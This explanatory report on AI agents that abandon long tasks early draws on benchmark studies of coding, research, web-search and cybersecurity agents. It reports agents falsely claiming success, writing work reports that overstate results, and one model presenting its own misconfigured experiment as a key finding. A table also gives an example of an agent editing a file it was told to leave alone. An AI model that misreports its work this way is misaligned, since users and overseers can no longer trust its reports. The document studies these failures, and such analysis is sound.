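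The weights mattered here too. The model that wrote the rubrics tended to choose sensible criteria but gave too much weight to secondary ones. In a separate test on earlier runs, Yao and colleagues adjusted the weights to fit known outcomes, and agreement on held-out pairs rose from 66.4% to 72.9%.

Even a perfect estimate of *V* would not get every pair right, because a promising run can still go wrong later. These rubrics also score an agent's behaviour, whereas the hidden checks behind *R* test its work, so the percentages don't apply directly to *R*. They are still some evidence that a plausible measure of progress can be a fairly weak predictor of success.

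### What the agent can see

Only the evaluator can see most of these scores. An agent deciding whether to continue can use only the text it reads, such as error messages, the results of public checks and the output of its own tests. Kimi K2.6 could not look up its score of 0.94. If all the public checks pass, an agent that has nearly finished the hidden cases may see much the same output as one that has barely started on them.

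In version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues hide the half-hourly scores from the agent. When the harness sends an agent back after a false completion, this shows that something is still wrong, but not whether one small fix or most of the task remains. PaperBench agents get even less information, because they never see the rubric and have to work out from the paper what to replicate.

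Evaluators hide the checks because an agent that can see all of them may write a program that passes them and does nothing else. But hiding them also makes it harder for an agent to know when to stop, so a benchmark with hidden tests partly measures how well agents judge their own work.

Some benchmarks give the agent more information about its progress while it works. Terminal-Bench (2026), whose task format Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench builds on, released a set of challenges in which agents build an entire codebase and get an extensive set of tests at the start, so they can count how many tests pass and see whether their last change helped. The tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* also provide feedback from the verifier during the run, so an agent can notice when a change has made things worse and undo it. In that study, six of the seven models finished with an average of at least 93% of the best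 score they had reached during a run, and the seventh averaged 80%.

No technical obstacle prevents agents from getting this kind of feedback more often. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on training agents, notes that the checks that determine final success can also run on unfinished work.

Li and colleagues analysed the shell commands in 1,135 runs of version 2.0 to test whether progress can be judged from an agent's actions, without access to the verifier. Runs that spent more of their commands editing files tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. These statistics helped to separate runs that solved the task from runs that didn't, but among the 800 runs that used the full three hours and still failed, they did not reliably show which had got further. A harness or human supervisor using them to decide which unfinished runs should get another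 hour would probably choose badly.

An agent can make up for some of the missing feedback by writing its own tests. If the pipeline agent calculated one station's averages by hand for the days around the clock change and compared them with its table, it would find the same mismatch as the hidden check while there was still time to fix it.

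## How and why agents stop too early

An agent that skips such a test may submit its work with the fault still in it, even though it has plenty of time left to fix it. Agents do this regularly, but it accounts for a minority of failures in the benchmark with the most detailed record of how runs end.

### How runs end

In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, each agent had 90 minutes. Li and colleagues sorted 660 unresolved runs by what ended them. The time limit ended 518 (79%), the agent's choice to stop ended 124 (19%), and faults in the harness ended the other 3%. The breakdown omits 72 of the 732 runs that missed the pass mark, but even if the agent had chosen to stop in all 72, quitting would account for only 27% of the 732.

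The rate of early abandonment could be lower or higher than 19%, because some agents that stopped would have failed anyway, and some that ran out of time had dropped a workable approach earlier.

Models differed in how far they had got when they stopped voluntarily. Kimi K2.7 Code had an average score of 0.51, MiniMax M3 had 0.42, and Kimi K2.6 had only 0.11. But Kimi K2.6 can't have often stopped long before the deadline, because its runs lasted 92.5 minutes on average, slightly more than the official limit.

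Only 14 of the 124 voluntary exits were false finishes, defined as exits with a score of at least 0.75. Half of these came from the legal task on which seven models stopped early, so they may reflect something misleading about that task. The definition also excludes an agent that announces success at 0.30, even though its claim is further from the truth. The other 110 exits presumably include both agents that thought they had finished and agents that had given up, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

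In other benchmarks, the agent has to report whether it succeeded. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write programs that control a robot, three agent configurations falsely reported success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. In *RUIBench* (2026), which also uses robots, the figures were 82.1% for Anthropic's Claude Code and 70.9% for OpenAI's Codex. These rates vary too widely for a single number to describe how often agents make false claims. *CodeActionBench* also notes that a run may hit its budget before the agent gives its verdict, so benchmarks with tight limits will record fewer false claims.

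### Early claims of success

Version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows the agents' judgment more clearly because a false claim of completion doesn't end the run. The two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, first claimed to have finished after medians of 7 and 8 minutes, respectively, of a three-hour run. Astra's successful runs took a median of 24 minutes. Astra's two medians cover different sets of runs, but it would probably have succeeded less often if the harness had accepted its first claim.

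Hunyuan hy4, GLM-5.3, Grok-4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often took 1.5 to 2.5 hours to make their first claim. Some of this delay is due to slowness rather than caution, since hy4 takes only about three steps in seven minutes.

In runs they never solved, Astra claimed completion 24 times on average, Sol 17 times and MiniMax M3 58 times. Li and colleagues found that 92% of all claims came from runs that never passed. That share is high partly because about 83% of runs never passed, and each of them could produce dozens of claims, whereas a successful run ends with its first correct one. The harness also doesn't penalize claims, so after one rejection an agent may claim success again simply to get its work checked. The time of the first claim is therefore better evidence of poor judgment than the number of claims.

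### Ideas dropped halfway

Models can also abandon a workable approach within a single chain of reasoning, before acting. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often trying several approaches. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "underthinking" for switching approaches too soon to find out whether a promising one works.

They mainly studied two open models of the time, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on hard questions in mathematics and science. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. That alone is weak evidence that switching does harm, because a harder problem would lead to both more switching and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore checked whether the abandoned ideas were any good:

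1. A language model split each response wherever a word such as "alternatively" marked a real change of approach.
2. Two other models read the problem, the correct answer and one of the ideas. They judged whether the idea could lead to that answer and rated their confidence out of 2.
3. An idea counted as correct if at least one of the two models gave it a 2.

By this test, over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct idea. In one response, the first idea took up 411 tokens and would have worked, but the model went on to 24 others and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. Wang, Liu and colleagues measure the waste as the share of tokens after the first correct idea, here 1 − 411/7681, or about 95%. The share averaged 65% for QwQ and 37% for DeepSeek-R1 over all wrong answers on AIME 2024, counting those with no correct idea as zero. On the hardest problems of another test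 set, MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 had the higher share, even though it is the stronger model.

Mistakes by the judging models could account for much of the 70% figure. In a test on 90 ideas whose outcome was known, the method accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. If these errors were independent, a response with six wrong ideas and no right ones would have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a correct idea. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but QwQ's responses on AIME 2024 contained 16 switching words on average, so the judging models had many chances to accept a wrong idea.

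Changing the behaviour is a better test. A language model scores every possible next token, then picks among the high-scoring ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues subtracted 3 from the scores of switching words during the first 600 tokens of each idea, which divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20.

| Model and test | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
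| QwQ, GPQA Diamond (science) | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every case, so the penalty seems to help a little. But the largest gain came with the smallest cut in switching, which is odd if dropped ideas were a major cause of wrong answers. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 not to give up on ideas halfway did not help, and its accuracy was 72.4%.

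### SmartSwitch

A penalty on switching makes it harder to leave bad ideas as well as good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to intervene only when the model is about to leave a promising idea. Whenever the model writes a word that signals a switch, a second model scores the idea being abandoned. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, inserts a prompt to explore the idea further, and lets the first model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

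This method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the switching penalty. On AIME 2025, intervening regardless of the score lowered the model's accuracy from 20.0% to 18.9%, while the selective version raised it to 36.7%.

These gains depend heavily on the exact threshold. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the small model scored only 30.0% on AIME 2024. The larger QwQ-32B scored 86.7% at 0.70 but 73.3% at either neighbouring value, which is worse than its 79.5% without SmartSwitch. There is no obvious reason for such a small change to matter so much. The paper describes its scores as averages over 32 responses per problem, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two 30-problem contests is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if each model had tried each problem once. If so, one problem changes a score by 3.3 points,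 and luck could explain a good part of the improvement.

Both papers tested models that AI companies have since replaced with much stronger ones, and they used mathematics and science questions, not agent tasks. However, *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents doing long research tasks also frequently abandon their current line of search. This may often be sensible, so it isn't evidence of underthinking by itself. But it helps to explain why signs of uncertainty in the first half of a run poorly predict whether it will fail. Halfway through, even the best signal had at most a 60% chance of ranking a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%.

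### What else ends long runs

Many runs fail because of an earlier mistake, regardless of when the agent stops. The HORIZON benchmark, which Wang, Bai and colleagues built for *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sorts failures into seven categories. The examples here use the weather pipeline.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions change, or the agent misses a change | A command fails silently and the agent carries on |
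| Instruction | The task is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | It ignores the word "local" in "local day" |
| Planning error | The agent takes the wrong steps or takes them in the wrong order | It deletes the raw files before checking the table |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | It assumes that all stations use Celsius |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent ignores an earlier instruction that is still in its context | It edits a file it was told to leave alone |
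| Memory limitation | Needed information no longer fits in the context | It loses track of which stations it has fixed |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | It averages temperatures that it converted wrongly |

The researchers made solvable tasks longer in stages and collected 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. A language model then categorized the failures. Planning errors were the most common, causing 94.9% of failures on robot tasks, 79.3% on databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% on operating-system tasks. Failures varied most on operating-system tasks, where another 25.9% came from instructions and 15.1% from memory limits.

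Models also failed in different ways. Memory limits caused 18.3% of failures by GPT-5-mini but 2.2% of those by Claude-4-Sonnet, which had more trouble with its environment (32.5%). But one of the paper's captions lists the same shares for older models from the two companies. The categories also leave room for judgment. Two human experts labelled 40 failures with an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The language model's score with one human was 0.84, but 40 cases is a small sample for seven categories.

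HORIZON has no category for stopping early. Its definitions of planning errors and false assumptions both mention premature stopping, and it classes declaring success despite visible error signals as misunderstanding the instructions. In one example of a false assumption, an agent had to find the total number of customer reviews. It opened a report on reviews by product, saw "126 records found", and answered 126. It stopped because it had misread the page and thought it had the answer. Telling such an agent to be more persistent would do little good unless it also checked what the number meant.

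### Weak self-checking

Weak self-checking is the best-supported explanation for early stopping. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model given the final camera images that the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. A judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim, so the significance of these figures depends on how often the model also rejects good work. Still, they suggest that the evidence of failure was usually in the images. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without making another observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way.

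Agents ignore evidence in other settings too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents working together. Most of the logs contained evidence that should have stopped the run. In about a third of the runs, an agent detected the problem, but detecting it never led to a fix.

Coding agents often infer too much from a narrow check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000. It then told the user to refresh the page to see everything, though it hadn't tested whether that would work. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default had no effect.

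Better checking might not turn these failures into successes. *Coati* (2026), a system for operating phone apps, audits each claim of completion before accepting it. Over three trials, the audit rejected 61 claims, and the agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. But some of the rejected work was probably already correct, so the audit may have turned fewer than 40 failures into successes. It rejected about 20 claims per trial, while the agent made only 9 false claims in a trial without the audit. In one run, the audit rejected a correct result three times because no single screen showed all six items that the agent had changed. The success rate was 89.7% both without the audit and in the matching trial with it. The clearer benefit was a drop in the share of accepted completions that were false, from 8.0% to 5.4%.

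### Crowded context

Some models wrap up early as they approach the limit on how much text they can read. Researchers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this. According to Anthropic, replacing the history with a summary wasn't enough to fix it, so engineers had the harness start a fresh context with notes from the previous one.

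This is fairly good evidence, because changing the context changed the behaviour. But it concerns one model and comes from that model's developer, Anthropic. The company uses the case as an example of how assumptions built into a harness can become outdated as models improve.

In *Lost in Context* (2026), models solving puzzles were less accurate and wrote shorter answers when their reasoning showed signs of context anxiety. The puzzles themselves may explain part of this, because models are more likely both to remark on length and to fail when a puzzle needs a long answer.

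*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to shorten their history. Without instructions about timing, Kimi first did so after using 29% of the available space, and Claude Opus after using 16%. Both had plenty of room left, so a shortage of space can't be the reason. The paper suggests that many models learn in training to keep their context short. When Kimi was instructed to consider shortening its history only at 85%, it first did so at about 84%. Shortening the history doesn't end the run, but it can remove information that the agent needs later.

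### Training that rewards short answers

Long answers cost money, so developers sometimes penalise length during training. For example, a model might get 1 point for a correct answer and lose 0.1 points for every 1,000 tokens. Using another 5,000 tokens would lower its score by 0.5 points, so it would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. On a hard task, the best policy under this hypothetical rule would often be to give up at once.

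In a milder case, *DLER* (2025) limited answers to 4,000 tokens during training. In one version, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens because it was learning mostly from easy problems that it could already solve briefly. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) tries to encourage longer answers by penalising wrong ones that fall short of a target length.

Both papers are about the length of a model's reasoning, not about agents that quit. The idea that length penalties cause today's agents to stop early is still a conjecture. To test it, a developer would have to train the same agent with and without the penalty and compare how its runs end.

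Binary reward could also encourage false claims, even without a length penalty. It gives 0 to both an honest admission of failure and a false claim of success, so an unsure agent loses no reward by claiming success. This explanation is also plausible but hasn't been measured.

### Real inability

Some agents stop because they have run out of useful things to try, and giving them more time would only increase the cost. Version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives an idea of how common this might be. The agent failed in 953 of 1,145 scored runs. Of the 77 tasks, 24 went unsolved by every model, and half of those 24 required the agent to diagnose and repair a broken pipeline.

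These numbers are only an upper limit on how often agents were unable to finish, because three hours may be too short and another attempt by the same model might have gone better. Showing that an agent was unable to finish would require the restart test. But most runs failed even though a false claim couldn't end them, so better stopping decisions alone would probably leave most of these tasks unsolved.

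## What happens when coding and research agents are kept working

More time would leave most of these tasks unsolved, but it turns some failures into successes. The half-hourly scores from version 2.0 of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench show how often and how late this happens. Li and colleagues count a run as solved once it scores at least 0.95 at a check.

### Three hours of coding

The median successful run took 57 minutes. The 42% of solves that came after the first hour were split evenly between the second and the third. These shares also give a rough chance that an unsolved run will succeed if it gets another hour:

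| Hour | Runs unsolved at the start | Solves during the hour | Chance of a solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,143 | about 110 | 9.6% |
| Second | about 1,030 | about 40 | 3.8% |
| Third | about 990 | about 40 | 4.0% |

The chance of a solve drops by more than half after the first hour and then stays level. Agents were still solving tasks in the third hour, so a fourth might well have produced more solves.

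Partial scores rose quickly at first and then slowly. The average was 0.29 at thirty minutes and 0.43 at the end, so the agents earned about two thirds of their final score in the first sixth of the time. After the first half hour, 267 of the 693 runs in this analysis gained more than 0.05, and 60 runs passed only after that point. The scores of the other 426 rose by 0.05 or less, stayed the same or fell. After the first hour, 181 runs gained more than 0.05, and 38 passed. Even among runs that never passed, every model's average was higher at three hours than at one.

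In 65 runs, the agent kept working but finished with a score more than 0.05 below its score at thirty or sixty minutes. Most of these runs were games or puzzles, in which a later action can ruin a good position or overwrite a correct file. In 54 of the 65, the agent was still working when the time limit ended the run and had not made up the loss. Gains of more than 0.05 after the first half hour were about four times as common as losses of that size.

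GPT-6 Astra, the top model, gained little from the extra time. It solved 27 tasks within half an hour and 34 of its 36 within an hour. On the tasks outside the reconstruction set, its average score rose from 0.53 at one hour to 0.56 at three, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.53 to 0.58. The harness kept sending Astra back to work, so it had not given up. It had probably solved most of the tasks it could, leaving the hardest. Among the other models, about half of all solves came after the first hour.

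### Slow models and persistent models

A late solve can mean that an agent kept trying, or only that it works slowly. Hunyuan hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved many tasks late, with median times of 121 and 141 minutes. A one-hour limit would have moved hy4 from fourth place to ninth and DeepSeek V4 Pro from eighth to thirteenth.

The two models were late for different reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed many steps, with a median of 147 per solved task, more than twice as many as Sol. hy4 needs few steps but is slow on each one. At MiniMax M3's speed of 23 seconds per step, hy4's 58 steps would take about 22 minutes, slightly less than Astra's median solve. hy4's late solves are therefore weak evidence of persistence. A tight step limit would have hurt DeepSeek V4 Pro more than it hurt hy4.

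Steps are an imperfect unit too, because a model that reasons at length before each command may do in one step what another takes five steps to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash and hy4 each solved 15 tasks, but Gemini averaged 836 calls per task and hy4 averaged 79, though Gemini ran under a different harness. Astra leads whichever unit is used. Within 50 steps, it solved 22 tasks, Sol solved 14, and no other model solved more than 10.

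### PaperBench without an early exit

Because the harness in version 2.0 rejects every false claim of completion, its results can't show how the same agents would have done if they could quit. A 2025 experiment with PaperBench comes closer to showing this. In its ordinary harness, an agent replicating a machine-learning paper worked until it chose to stop or 12 hours had passed. Starace and colleagues read some of the logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

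The researchers then ran three of the six models in a harness with no option to stop early and with new prompts that encouraged them to work piece by piece.

| Model | Ordinary harness | No early exit, new prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested | |
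| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested | |

o1 and o3-mini, which had often quit early, improved, while Claude, which had not, got worse, as one would expect if early stopping had held back the OpenAI models. But the prompts changed at the same time, and Starace and colleagues think the new ones suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect that Claude would have beaten o1 if they had removed the early exit and left the prompts alone. Without that experiment, nobody can tell how much of o1's 11-point gain came from persistence.

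The timing of o1's progress makes the new prompts a plausible explanation for its higher score. In a longer test on four of the papers, the researchers let o1 work for 36 hours and graded its work periodically. Its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. If o1 can earn most of its points in an hour, then either it had been quitting within that hour in the ordinary harness, or the new prompts improved its early work. In either case, most of the gain can't have depended on working for 12 hours. Raising the limit from 12 hours to 36 increased o1's average score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

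Agents also made little use of the chance to run long experiments. The scripts they submitted to reproduce a paper's results could run for up to 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average.

Humans made better use of the time. Eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one attempted the same four papers, with three separate attempts at each. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. o1 was ahead in the early hours, perhaps because the humans were still reading, but they overtook it after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the humans reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because it takes the best of three human attempts but an average for o1, and the humans could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. But these advantages can't easily explain why the humans kept improving long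 after o1 had levelled off.

### Early and late gains in research

AI companies have since replaced all of these models. *Beyond Final Scores*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, covers seven models from 2026, which each had to improve 36 poorly performing programs. The agent had 2 to 12 hours, depending on the task, and each model made three attempts. The agent saved a version after every round of changes, and the verifier scored each version from 0 to 1.

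Two measures show when the improvement came. The first is the share of its best score that the agent reached in the first round. The second is the share of the remaining possible improvement that it gained in later rounds. If the first version scores 0.4 out of 1 and the best one scores 0.7, the first measure is 57% (0.4/0.7) and the second is 50% (0.3/0.6).

| Model | Scored rounds per run | Share of best score in first round | Share of remaining room filled later |
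|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 46% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1 | 45% | 47% |
| LongCat 2.0 | 5.4 | 58% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 5.2 | 53% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.9 | 64% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 84% | 17% |

Models that went through more rounds improved more after the first one. The others may have stopped too soon, but the causation could also run the other way, since an agent that keeps finding improvements has more versions to save. A model with few rounds may also do a lot of work between saves. Gemini compiled or built its program about 7.5 times per round, more often than any other model.

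A run with few rounds could still score well. Gemini's best version scored 0.667 on average, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.680, because Gemini started so well.

Setbacks were fairly common. GPT-5.5 made its program worse in about 13% of rounds, and the other models did so in 5% to 8%. Li, Yang and colleagues gave agents credit for how completely and quickly they recovered the lost score. Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 earned about 70% of this credit, GPT-5.5 earned 61%, and Gemini earned 32%. Gemini's figure is based on few setbacks because it went through so few rounds.

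In the same study, the researchers tested what an agent gains from its earlier work besides the program itself. Near the middle of a run, they split it into two branches. The agent carried on in one, while in the other a fresh session of the same model received the program without the history, notes or code comments. The researchers then compared the next version of the program that each branch saved.

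Across 32 tasks, keeping the history raised the next score for six of the seven models, by between 0.036 (Opus 4.7) and 0.145 (LongCat 2.0). Kimi's average fell by 0.013 because a few of its unfinished versions scored zero, but the history helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. Agents with a history could avoid dead ends and reuse settings they had already tuned. Less often, they held on to a wrong conclusion or kept refining an approach that had little room for improvement.

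In these research tasks, remembering failed attempts usually helped more than it hurt, although Yang's work on retries suggested that failed attempts contaminate later ones. When an agent quits halfway, whoever takes over its files therefore loses the benefit of its memory, even if every file is intact. The experiment measures this loss for only one round, and a fresh agent might soon rediscover what the old one had learned.

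How an agent continues working can matter as much as whether it continues. Li, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the harness for LongCat 2.0 over four rounds, using three of the tasks. After every five saved versions, the revised harness prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. It also instructed the agent to restore its best version before finishing. On one task, an agent that had been refining Python code switched to C after one of these prompts, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

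The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revision and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 from the same harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated types of task. Several instructions changed together, so it isn't clear which helped.

### Relying on the first attempt

Agents in that study received a score after every round. Much research provides no such score, so an agent has to decide for itself whether its first result is good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six models met that standard. In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

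A pilot experiment from the previous month went wrong when GPT-6 Astra, which had to test other models, set their token budget too low (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Instead of raising the budget and rerunning the experiment, Astra reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator who treats every timeout as proof of inability makes the same mistake. A longer deadline wouldn't have helped, because Astra showed no sign of having noticed a problem.

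Astra was one of the two leaders in that round, and its work met 65% of the requirements on average. As with PaperBench's scores, this doesn't mean it was 65% of the way to doing the job.

Heavy spending on computing doesn't guarantee a research result either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

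### Searching past the first answer

Web search allows a cleaner test of continued work, because an answer can take many searches to find but only a few to check. The BrowseComp benchmark has about 1,200 questions of this kind. One asks for a video game from 1992 and gives clues about other games in the same series, for example that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, tried several ways of making three open models work longer on a random sample of 100 questions. Raising the search limit alone did little, because the agents often stopped before they reached it. When its limit rose from 15 searches to 50, Qwen3 searched only slightly more and its accuracy fell.

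The researchers then used a method called budget forcing. After the agent gave its answer, the harness allowed it more searches and prompted it to explore other approaches. A single round more than doubled the number of searches GLM-4.5 made and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 8% to 18% over several rounds.

A gain of eight questions out of 100 could partly be luck. With a limit of 50 searches, GLM-4.5 scored 19% here and 16% in another experiment, so scores can vary by a few points by chance. But eight points is well above that, and Qwen3 gained ten, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

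Further pushes to keep working helped less and less, and too many lowered accuracy. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to reason coherently over such long runs. An agent made to continue searching after finding the right answer also has more chances to replace it with a wrong one.

Starting again had more potential to improve results. In 32 separate attempts per question, GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once for 67% of the questions, compared with 16% for a single attempt. But extra attempts are only useful if the right one can be identified. Kimi K2 found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for about 34% of the questions, but its most common answer was right for only about 12%.

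Checking answers was a better use of extra searches than making more attempts. GLM-4.5 needed about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. With eight attempts per question and a majority vote, it scored 35.7%. Increasing the attempts to 32 took about 560 more searches per question and raised the score to 40.8%. Having a second copy of the model check the original eight answers instead took only about 100 more searches and raised the score to 45%.

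*Beyond Final Scores* also suggests that making separate attempts can help a lot. The strongest of the seven models it tested beat the weakest by 0.237 on the average of three attempts, but by only 0.122 on the best of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not on every attempt. If an agent has stalled, a fresh attempt may therefore be more useful than another hour on the old one, provided there is a way to tell which result is better.

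### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied much larger budgets, measured in tokens. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on computer-security tasks. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

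Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million therefore helps about as much as going from 5 million to 10 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, many of which levelled off early. AISI used the same kind of harness for both, so the difference probably comes mostly from the models. AISI notes that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that results from METR suggest some software tasks may not benefit in the same way.

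Agents also made partial progress on two longer security tests, with 32 and 7 steps. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better models made a much bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the 7-step test, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

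Those results soon became outdated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts and the shorter 7-step test in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step test in 3 of 10. The token budget still mattered for these stronger models, since none that AISI tested finished the 32-step test with fewer than 30 million tokens.

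A small budget also cuts off long tasks more than short ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looks at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and finds that its token count rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the security tasks that the leading models completed 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. On one long task, GPT-5.5 failed some attempts under the 2.5-million limit but succeeded every time without the limit.

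Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, but on HealthBench, which tests models on health care, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. This would fit the BrowseComp results, where checking was a good use of searches. It would also explain why Astra didn't fix its flawed experiment, since no failing test showed that the setup was wrong.

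Agents use far larger budgets on some coding projects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark, developed with METR, in which agents rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest would take a human engineer weeks or months. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not.

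### Which evidence shows cause

These studies differ in how well they show that stopping causes failure. Forced continuation is the most direct evidence, because it overrides the agent's decision to stop and measures the result. The best example is budget forcing on BrowseComp. The agent had already given its answer and was pushed to continue whether or not that answer was right, so the push did not hint at whether the answer was right. The final score also accounts for any right answers that became wrong during the extra work. PaperBench's second harness is weaker evidence because it also changed the prompts.

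Even budget forcing doesn't isolate the effect of persistence. It gave GLM-4.5 both more searches and a suggestion to try other approaches, and the suggestion may explain part of the result.

Larger budgets can show that an evaluator's limit caused a failure, as with GPT-5.5's long task. They are a poor test of whether agents quit too soon, because an agent that quits never reaches the limit. Qwen3 gained nothing from a limit of 50 searches, but its accuracy more than doubled when budget forcing made it keep searching.

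Watching a single run over time shows the least about an agent's decision to stop. The link between rounds and improvement in *Beyond Final Scores* comes from watching runs this way, so it can't show whether Gemini would have gained from ten more rounds. But watching one run works fairly well for judging a time limit. The half-hourly scores in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare each run's later results with its earlier ones, so a lucky run can't make three hours look better than one. The main weakness is that an agent with a one-hour deadline might have worked differently from the start.

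A better experiment would let agents run until they choose to stop, then randomly assign the stopped runs to three groups. One group would continue after a neutral message, another would use the same extra budget for a fresh attempt, and the third would use it to check the answer. If continuing worked better than starting over, the agents had probably abandoned a sound approach too early.

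## Training agents on tasks they cannot yet finish

A harness can push an agent to continue, but only during the current run. To change how the model behaves without that push, developers have to train it. For long tasks this often means reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. It works worst on the tasks that most need persistence, because a model that never finishes a task produces no successes to learn from.

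### Learning from groups of runs

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each run with the group's average. A run with score *rᵢ* gets an "advantage" of

*Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄*

where *r̄* is the average score of the group. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) The trainer then makes every token in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

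Suppose eight runs attempt the weather pipeline under binary reward and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.125, so the successful run gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failed run gets −0.125. If all eight fail, the average is 0 and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if one run repaired everything except the clock change. It also learns nothing if all eight succeed, because every advantage is again 0.

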